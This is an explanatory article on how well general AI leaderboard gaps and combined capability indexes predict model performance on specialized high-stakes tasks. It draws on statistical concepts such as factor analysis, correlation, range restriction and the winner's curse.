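# Do leaderboard gaps between AI models predict performance on specialized high-stakes tasks?

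## What a leaderboard gap is taken to show

There are hundreds of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, and people usually compare them by benchmark. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adopts a narrower definition, in which a dataset and scoring rule become a benchmark once researchers take them up as a shared way of comparing methods. A leaderboard lists models in order of score, and a combined index turns a model's scores on several benchmarks into a single number.

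A leaderboard gap is the difference between two models' scores on a general benchmark or a combined index. If model A beats model B by five points overall, a hospital or a law firm might expect A to do better on its own work, and might skip the expense of testing that. Whether this is sensible depends largely on what went into the score.

### Three leaderboards

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. According to the research firm Contrary Research, a visitor types a prompt, two models answer side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. On 22 November 2026, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527, Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520, and Anthropic's Claude Fable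 5.2 eighth at 1,502.

Those gaps correspond to small differences in expected win rate. Under the usual chess convention, a player who leads by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games. A seven-point lead therefore corresponds to 51 wins in 100 games, and the 25-point gap between first and eighth place corresponds to between 53 and 54. On Arena's separate board for software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one point.

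The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, needs no voters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computes it from existing benchmark results. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who assume that each model has one number for its capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. In its simplest form the expected score is

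1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest where capability equals difficulty. C is a latent ability, meaning that nobody observes it directly. The statistician infers it as the value that best fits the scores the model actually got. Because every benchmark sits on the same scale, the method can compare models that never took the same tests, though Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

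Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer versions of both now lead the index. The effect of a two-point gap on benchmark scores depends on the benchmark. With an invented slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 165, models at 166 and 164 would score about 52.5% and 47.5%. If the difficulty were 130 instead, both would score about 97%, half a percentage point apart.

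Leaderboard scores also have a margin of error. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 5 has 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The 0.9-point lead is small compared with the intervals, which are each about six points wide. Their overlap does not prove a tie, however, because two models evaluated on many of the same tests share some of their error.

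The third leaderboard is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. People choose the index's weights instead of deriving them from a statistical fit. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One test, with a 15% weight, consists of long business projects with thousands of source files. Another has 3,000 knowledge questions, on which accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding made-up answers for 5%. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 65, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second.

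An average score can hide large differences in a model's performance across fields. The AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose overall score of 26.0 combines 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. The ECI can hide such differences too. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall, but Lee finds it three points behind on software engineering alone. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

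The leaderboards also disagree with each other. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on one and eighth on another. Artificial Analysis scores Gemini 4 Neon slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon, while Arena puts Neon 15 points behind. They can both be right, because Arena's voters judge what the site calls "everyday chat" and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index mostly covers office work, code and science. A buyer who relies on a single leaderboard is therefore choosing which kinds of task to compare models on, perhaps without noticing.

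### The target task and its stakes

The target task is the specialized task for which somebody is choosing a model, with its own cases, users and consequences of error. It might be sorting patients' messages by urgency, finding the dangerous clause in a contract or deciding which security alerts need a human's attention. General indexes may include little of this work. Artificial Analysis tests models on health conversations and legal work, but it reports both results outside its Intelligence Index, which it says may not apply directly to every use case. The company has also built indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* says these weight each capability by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks. These indexes are closer to the target task, but a capability that is rarely needed can still be important.

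The difference matters most when the task is high-stakes. Errors on such a task are hard or impossible to reverse, as when a patient dies or a filing deadline passes. Some errors are also much worse than others. Sending someone with indigestion to the emergency room wastes an afternoon, but telling someone with a heart attack to lie down can kill them. The cases that matter most are often rare, so an ordinary sample of test questions includes few of them. People also act on the output, often without being able to check it.

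Suppose 1,000 people write to a clinic about chest pain, and 20 of them are having a heart attack. Model A classifies 960 messages correctly but misses 10 of the heart attacks. Model B classifies 940 correctly because it raises more false alarms, but it misses 2 heart attacks. Model A leads by two percentage points in accuracy, but most clinics would want model B.

### Order, size and adequacy

A buyer can read three claims into a leaderboard gap. The order claim is that the higher-scoring model is also better on the target task. The size claim is about how much better it is. The adequacy claim is that one or both models are good enough to use.

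A leaderboard can rank two models in the right order for tax work even when neither does the work adequately. On Arena, Claude Fable 5.1 has 1,502 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has 1,498. They finish in the same order on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test in which AI agents search client records for problems the client may have overlooked and prepare the tax work. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of its attempts and Muse Spark 1.3 passed 3.6%. A pass requires 95% on the grading rubric, so by that standard even Fable 5.1 produced substandard work about nine times in ten.

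The size of an Arena gap is also a poor guide to the difference in pass rates. A four-point gap means the higher-rated model wins 51 of 100 comparisons, yet one of these two models passed more than twice as often as the other. The order of the models does not always hold either. Gemini 4 Argon ranks well above both on Arena but passed 3.2% of the tax attempts, fewer than either.

Judging whether a model is adequate also requires a standard, which a comparison between two models does not provide. Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the organization's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI. Some might have met a lower standard, such as producing a rough draft for a specialist to rewrite.

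Many practitioners seem to be cautious in this way. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 and found them comfortable using benchmarks for relative comparisons. They might rule out a model because of a low score, but they would not necessarily deploy one because of a high score. Hardy and colleagues recruited this small group partly through professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of how some careful users reason than of what the typical buyer does.

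### Some statistical vocabulary

The standard deviation of a set of scores is roughly their typical distance from the average. If four models score 55, 55, 65 and 65, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 5. A two-point gap is then 0.4 standard deviations, which is more useful than "two points" when two tests have different scales.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together across the same models. The usual version is calculated by converting each score into standard deviations above or below its test's average, multiplying each model's two converted scores, and averaging the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

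Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. With n models and no ties, a common formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, S is 4. The rank correlation is then a seemingly high 0.8, even though a different model finishes first on each test.

Neither kind of correlation changes if every model's score on the target task falls by 40 points. A correlation can therefore support a claim about how the models rank on that task without showing whether any of them is good enough for it.

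A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Hardy and colleagues point out that this is harder to achieve for decision-making under uncertainty or ethical reasoning than for speech recognition, where success is fairly easy to define. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a separate result that people care about, such as how well a model later performs on a hospital ward. A test can have construct validity without much predictive validity. For example, an excellent pharmacology exam measures knowledge of pharmacology but may be a poor predictor of who will notice that a patient has stopped taking their pills.

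### From a score to an outcome

Getting from a leaderboard gap to a better result in the clinic takes four steps, and different things have to hold at each.

The inference first treats a higher score as evidence of greater ability. This requires that the difference not come from luck, leaked test questions or training aimed at the test. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would lead its index to overestimate some models. The benchmark must also measure the same thing in both models, a property called measurement invariance.

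The next step is to infer performance on the target task from ability. This works only if the task depends on the ability behind the score heavily enough that the lower-scoring model cannot make up the difference with a specific ability, such as a better grasp of drug interactions. People who expect the inference to hold rely largely on the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks.

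Performance on a test of the target task must then carry over to real use. Even a good triage test can differ from real use in ways that affect performance. Patients may leave out the important symptom, the hospital's software may cut off long notes, and the case mix (the proportions of different kinds of case) may differ from the test's. The problem of transportability is whether a result from one setting can be used to derive the result in another, under stated assumptions about how the two differ.

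The last inference is that a model that does better in real use also leads to better outcomes. This can fail because a doctor may ignore a correct warning, or catch a wrong answer before it does harm. The better model may also be so slow or long-winded that people don't finish reading its answers. Its better output improves outcomes only if it leads people to make better decisions, and those decisions change what happens to the patient, the client or the network.

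Several fairly reliable steps can be much less reliable in combination. Suppose each of the four steps preserves the order of two models 90% of the time, independently of the others. The final order will then match the leaderboard order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That 70% includes the 66% of cases where no step reverses the order, and the rest are cases where an even number of reversals cancel out. The real steps are neither independent nor equally reliable, and a wide gap should survive better than a narrow one, so the figure is only a rough guide to how quickly confidence should fall. It also applies only to the order claim. For a size claim, a buyer would need to know how a gap at each step converts into a gap at the next, and for an adequacy claim, how well the model performs in absolute terms in use.

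## Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as math and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same category.

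The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explained this. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or just a convenient summary of the correlations, and AI researchers now have a similar disagreement about benchmark scores.

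### The case for trusting a general score

The best reason to trust a general score is that a few of a model's benchmark scores predict the rest quite well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores and predicted them from the others, using a method that describes each model with two numbers. The median error was 4.6 points.

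They also simulated the arrival of new models by predicting scores for each of 27 models using only data from before its release and five of its own scores. The median error barely rose, to 4.83 points. Some of that error must be noise in the data, because running the same benchmark with different software can shift a score by more than five points.

The predictions put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, allowing a five-point margin on the true scores. That is impressive, but the margin means that mistakes about models with close scores don't count, and a buyer choosing between two models is often comparing scores less than five points apart. Still, someone who knows only that one model is far ahead of another on general benchmarks should expect it to score higher on most other benchmarks.

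### The factor model

A buyer's own task is unlikely to be among those 133 benchmarks. The factor model shows what a general score implies about a new task:

x = m + λg + s + e

Here x is a model's score on the task, and the intercept m is the average model's score. General ability, g, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below average. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises for each standard deviation of g. Specific ability, s, is the model's lasting strength or weakness on this task beyond what g predicts, and e is error, such as a lucky draw of questions.

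Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives the gap on the new task:

x_A − x_B = λ(g_A − g_B) + (s_A − s_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The intercept cancels out, though a buyer would need it to judge whether either model is adequate. If the buyer knows nothing about the two models' specific abilities, and these are unrelated to g, the expected difference in specific ability is zero. The same is true of the errors. The expected gap is therefore λ(g_A − g_B).

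Suppose the task is contract review, λ is 8 points per standard deviation, and A leads B by half a standard deviation in general ability. We would then expect A to score 4 points higher. But if B's developer paid lawyers to write training examples, and this raised B's specific ability 6 points above A's, B will win by 2 points on average. Testing both models on more contracts would shrink the error but not the difference in specific ability, which a buyer could discover only by testing the models on contracts.

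The correlations between benchmarks give a rough idea of how large specific ability is. If g is the only thing two benchmarks share, and scores are in standard deviations, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. A correlation of 0.73 would then fit two loadings of about 0.85. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that g explains, so g would explain 73%, leaving 27% for specific ability and error together.

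The remaining 27% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.27, or 0.52, so the difference between two models' remainders has a standard deviation of 0.52 × √2, or about 0.73. By comparison, a lead of a full standard deviation in general ability adds only 0.85 to the expected gap. If model A leads by a tenth of a standard deviation, its expected advantage is less than 0.09, which differences in specific ability and error can easily outweigh.

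The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows g, but buyers can only estimate it from benchmark scores. Those scores partly reflect abilities specific to the benchmarks, including any that come from training for the tests.

### Principal component analysis

Researchers often use principal component analysis, or PCA, to measure how much of the variation in scores a single number can account for. It works as follows:

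1. Put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns, and convert each score to standard deviations from that benchmark's average.
2. Give each benchmark a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and calculate every model's weighted total.
3. Find the weights that make these totals vary as much as possible between models. The resulting totals are the first principal component.
4. Divide their variance by the number of benchmarks. This gives the share of all the variation that the component explains.
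5. Repeat the search for further components, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The first component's weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. When every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.73 would give 76%, while ten unrelated benchmarks would give 10% in a very large sample of models. In a small sample, chance alone makes the first component larger, so researchers often compare their result with components from random data, a check called parallel analysis.

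Unlike the factor model, PCA has no separate term for error, so a quirk of one benchmark, such as an odd answer format, can affect the component. Factor analysis treats part of each benchmark's variance as specific to that benchmark and estimates factors only from the variance the benchmarks share.

### How much one number explains

Estimates of how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single general factor explains range from about half to 90%. The lowest is from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and the highest is from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis and reported figures in between.

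| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 or later | about half |

Benchmark scores rise together partly because newer models do better than older ones on nearly every benchmark, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

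The higher figures reflect real progress over time, which someone deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model should count. The lower figures are more relevant to a buyer choosing between two models from the same month, because the trend doesn't help with that choice. Comparing only models of similar strength also weakens the correlation, an effect called range restriction.

Small samples can produce strong patterns by chance. Krakauer also analyzed four benchmarks within successive periods, using eight, seven and four models, and found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 80% to 64%. The decline might suggest that models are becoming more specialized, but Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm the change. With only four models, even random scores can produce a share of 64%.

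Epoch AI's correlations have a similar weakness, since some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. Zhu's sample is also smaller than it looks, because a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting and the same model can appear several times.

The effect of missing scores is harder to assess. Krakauer and Zhu kept only models with complete results, which favors popular models. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This could inflate the general component, because it assumes that models that are similar on some tests are similar on others. It could also add noise if the models were matched on only a few shared scores.

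The first component in the PCA explained half of the variance, but it would have explained about three-quarters if the benchmarks had all correlated at 0.73. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of benchmarks. The correlation study kept only those with enough models in common, while the PCA included tests of computer use, video and a factory-building game.

The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed are less varied, and mostly cover science, math, code and following instructions. Even so, their loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The general factor therefore explains 59% of the variance in scores on Humanity's Last Exam (0.77 squared). Even among mainstream tests, a leaderboard gap should predict performance better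 on some tasks than on others.

Choices about method also matter. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. One factor, which they labeled specialized domain knowledge, included a medical exam and a collection of legal tasks. This seems to be the specific ability a hospital or law firm should care about.

This is weak evidence, though, because the task with the highest loading on this factor was BoolQ, a set of ordinary yes-or-no reading questions. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated, which tends to split a general factor into several smaller ones. They used a fairly permissive rule for deciding how many factors to keep, whereas Zhu used a stricter one and kept only one factor.

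Zhu also tested specialized work more directly, using the four of the twelve benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that software agents do. These four did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu predicted each of them from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on scores scaled to a variance of 1. This advantage appeared with the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. A general score therefore seems to contain most, but not all, of the information useful for predicting this kind of professional benchmark.

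### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI found a second component that was barely larger than random data would produce. Relative to their general level, models that scored high on it were better at simulated office work and operating a computer, and worse at video, visual physics puzzles and research-level math. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

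This borderline result could be a fluke, especially with so many scores filled in. But it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

Krakauer also looked for specialization by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden. But the average shows very little, because when the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remaining scores must nearly sum to zero, which forces the average correlation to around −0.25. The more interesting result is that competition math still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and grade-school arithmetic with coding.

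### One deep ability or many trained ones

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would explain so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it make their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but every large developer works on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores rise together in both worlds, so finding a single dominant component, as also happens in cybersecurity benchmarks, doesn't show which one we are in.

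The two explanations make different predictions about an unusual task, such as interpreting one hospital's private shorthand for drug doses. If there is one deep ability, the task should have a high loading, and the model with the highest general scores should do better even though nobody trained it for the task. If abilities are contingent, general scores should predict little about which model does best. The winner might be whichever model happened to see similar notes in training.

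As a test, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure it has not leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the contingent world look more plausible than it is.

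Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test. They gave ten models 140 visual puzzles, each showing a grid of shapes with one missing and eight options for filling it. The models' puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on general benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved about 49% of the puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, while people average 81%.

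A general score would have misled a buyer about this task. But the result is weaker evidence for the contingent world, because only ten models were tested and several scored close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, which leaves little real variation to correlate. The combined score on all of the paper's cognitive tests, including text versions, correlated at 0.86 with general benchmarks.

A more convincing experiment would be to train one copy of an open-weight model on extra math and another on extra legal work, then test both on unrelated tasks. If a deep ability exists and this training raises it, both copies should improve on the unrelated tasks. If the abilities are separate, each copy should improve mainly at what it practiced. A related approach, train-before-test, gives every model the same preparation for a task before comparing them, to reduce the effect of differences in earlier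 practice.

Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent view, partly because developers spend so heavily on specialized training data. That spending is not conclusive evidence, since training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. Whichever view is right, a buyer can expect a general score to be most reliable for work that all the leading developers train for, and least reliable for work that few of them have thought about.

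### Separating ability from size

A general factor might also reflect how large the models are. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between pairs of parts was 0.64. When Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and correlated the prediction errors instead, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one part still tend to do well on the others.

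Kearns then built a three-level "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI model's size influences several abilities and these abilities influence its benchmark scores. An AI model with n parameters has abilities w·log n plus a remainder that size doesn't explain, where w contains one coefficient for each ability. To predict the scores, Kearns multiplies the abilities by their loadings, which measure how strongly each ability affects each benchmark, and adds an error specific to each benchmark. Kearns puts the predicted scores on an S-shaped scale to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%.

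An ordinary factor analysis of the same data found one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the two largest factors had 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mainly a proxy for size. But a version with the S-shaped scale and no information about size gave almost the same split, with factors at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size.

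To test how well the statistical model predicts scores on a new benchmark, Kearns left out each of the 19 parts in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models to learn how those estimates related to scores on the missing part, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a PCA-based method and 3.561 for model size alone.

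Benchmark scores are much more informative than model size. The advantage over PCA is doubtful, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and about 70% of it came from one set of puzzles about when events could have happened.

Predicting the top 20% of models from the rest is a hard test, but a buyer considering a model that has just taken the lead faces a similar problem. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* examines the related problem of estimating a full benchmark score from a few questions, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. All the methods relied on similarity between models, and their accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than those they had learned from.

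## What a correlation says about two close rivals

A correlation describes a whole group of models, but a buyer is usually choosing between two or three of the best. The group may range from a small model that fits on a phone to the newest one from Anthropic or Google, and those two will score very differently on almost any test. Such wide differences alone can make the correlation high, so a high correlation may be of little help in predicting which of two similar models will do better in a clinic.

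### The chance that the leader also wins

Suppose we convert the models' general scores and their target-task scores to standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. If the scores are jointly normal, a scatterplot of the models looks like an oval cloud around a straight line. A model's target-task score y then depends on its general score x as follows:

y = rx + √(1 − r²) z

Here z is whatever the general score doesn't predict, such as a specific ability or a lucky draw of questions. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If model A leads model B by d standard deviations on the leaderboard, the gap on the target task is

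y_A − y_B = rd + √(1 − r²) (z_A − z_B)

The average gap is rd. The difference between two unrelated z's has a variance of 2, so the actual gap varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). Model A wins if the gap is above zero, and the chance of that is

Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t.

With r = 0.64, a figure from medicine, and a lead for A of 0.2 standard deviations, rd is 0.128 and the divisor is 1.087, so A's chance of winning is Φ(0.118), or about 55%. If A leads by two standard deviations, the chance is about 88%. On an index with a standard deviation of 10 points, these leads are 2 and 20 points.

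| Correlation | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 53% | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 0.64 | 55% | 62% | 72% | 88% |
| 0.73 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 61% | 77% | 93% | over 99% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a leader with a small lead has only a 61% chance.

The correlation supports the size claim even less than the order claim. With r = 0.64 and a leaderboard lead of 0.2 standard deviations, the expected lead on the target task is 0.13 standard deviations, and the typical deviation from that is 1.09. Even for a leaderboard lead of two standard deviations, the 95% prediction interval on the target task runs from losing by 0.85 to winning by 3.4.

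The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter at every level, though guessing and the ceiling at 100% both tend to bend it. It also assumes that both models come from the population that r describes, and that the benchmark is no easier for one model than for another of equal ability. Finally, it assumes that the buyer has no other relevant information, such as that B's developer has just bought a million contracts to train on.

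The 55% figure also depends on the two z's being unrelated. Models from the same developer probably share some strengths and weaknesses, which makes the leaderboard a slightly better guide to their order. If their z's have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 57%.

Noise in the target-task scores has little effect on the chance that the leader is truly better. If only 80% of the variance in those scores were real and the rest came from using too few questions, the correlation with true performance would be 0.64/√0.8, or 0.72, and the chance would rise from 55% to 56%.

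### Comparing only similar models

The effect of range restriction can be calculated. If a researcher leaves out the weak models, and the general scores of the rest have u times the original standard deviation, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the researcher chose the models by general score alone, and that the line and the scatter around it stay the same. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If the general scores on a buyer's shortlist are only a quarter as spread out as those of the full set, the numerator is 0.18 and the denominator 0.71, so the correlation falls to about 0.26. It falls even though the models and tests are unchanged, because the shortlisted models vary much less in general ability but just as much in specific abilities.

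The formula gives the leader a 56% chance whether the correlation and the lead are both measured in the full group or both on the shortlist. The correlation is lower on the shortlist, but a lead of 0.2 standard deviations in the full group becomes 0.8 there, so the lower correlation shouldn't be counted as a second penalty. Combining the correlation across all models, 0.73, with the lead on the shortlist, 0.8, would wrongly give the leader a 73% chance.

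### Luck at the top

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. Suppose ten models would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and each is tested on its own random set of 500. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and the highest of the ten will average about 73%, roughly three points above the winner's true accuracy. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

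Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*, including SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark has 500 software-engineering tasks and 173 entries, each a model and the software that runs it. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, ranked the entries again on that sample, and repeated the process 5,000 times.

The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, each came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the top tier and estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Using 268 tasks instead of 500 probably makes the ranking look a little less stable than it is, but not by enough to make a one-point lead reliable.

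They also checked their correction by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winning scores were off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. The problems were largest on short benchmarks. On a 50-task instruction-following test, for example, the correction was 3.9 points and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* addresses the claim buyers care about most, that the top-ranked model really is the best. In simulations that drew new sets of prompts, using data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time.

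The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a confidence set of plausible winners. The method, Multiple Comparisons with the Best, resamples the prompts many times while keeping all the models' results on each prompt together. It drops a model only when there is strong evidence that another is better, even after accounting for the number of comparisons. The set contains the true best model at least 95% of the time. On six tasks calibrated to the leaderboard, the sets contained 8 to 35 models.

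A rate of 0% is less serious than it sounds if the true best model is only a tenth of a point ahead of the one named the winner. The size of the sets is more useful to buyers. If 20 models could plausibly be the best, they have little reason to pay extra for the one ranked first.

Rankings based on votes have similar problems. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Arena. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile new study warns* describes a lead so thin that removing two votes swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top. Those votes recorded surprise losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Removing two at random would almost never change which model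 leads.

Developers can also select among their own variants before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing a model that took second place. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score among them would still have been about two standard errors too high. The win-probability formula accounts for ordinary noise in general scores, which lowers r, but not for the upward bias that one company can gain by picking the best of 27 scores.

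### How much the ranking depends on the subject

More questions of the same kind reduce the noise, but they don't show how the models would rank in another subject. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, studied this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions from each subject, with results for 15 models on 100 versions of the prompt. They tested every pair of models for a difference and used the results to give each model a range of plausible ranks.

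Treating all 570,000 answers from each model as separate observations gave every model its own rank, but that result applies only to those exact questions and prompts. Treating the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects an exam might cover made the intervals overlap, and three different models could have been fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample gave almost the same clear ranking as the first analysis. The ranking therefore depends more on the choice of subjects than on the wording of the prompts, so it may be less reliable for a buyer whose subject isn't on the exam.

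Neuhof and Benjamini found 27 MMLU subjects, including virology, in which nearly all 15 models were statistically indistinguishable. An overall lead on MMLU therefore comes disproportionately from the other 30 subjects, such as clinical knowledge, where the models fell into several distinct groups. The models may still differ in their knowledge of virology, because a test of 100 questions can easily miss a difference of several points.

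*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) predicts a model's rank on an untested subject. The method finds the model's plausible ranks on each known subject, then trims the extremes to get an interval for the next one. Neuhof and Benjamini built these intervals from 47 MMLU subjects and checked them on the other 10. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a stable rank, while the other models' ranks varied with the subject.

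Their settings guaranteed only that an interval would contain the true rank at least 45% of the time. That guarantee also assumes that the new subject comes from the same distribution as MMLU's 57 subjects. A hospital's triage queue does not, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Rankings on tasks outside the leaderboard

*The Fault in Our LLM Leaderboards* (Jandaghi and Ahrabian, 2025) took a more direct approach by comparing how models ranked on common leaderboards with how they ranked on a range of tasks outside those leaderboards. The correlations were moderate at best and often below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, a model that leads another by one standard deviation on the leaderboard has about a 66% chance of beating it on the target task.

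Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that call for similar reasoning, such as working out what a speaker is hinting at. A model's rank on a task differed from its rank on a benchmark by six places on average. Random shuffling would give an average difference of 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted task rank poorly. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared about one model at best.

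But one of the benchmarks, WinoGrande, had a correlation of 0.88 with a test of whether models can track people's false beliefs, so transfer seems to depend heavily on the task. The low averages are also partly due to noise, since one of the eight tasks had only 31 questions. Commonsense benchmarks are also narrower than a general index.

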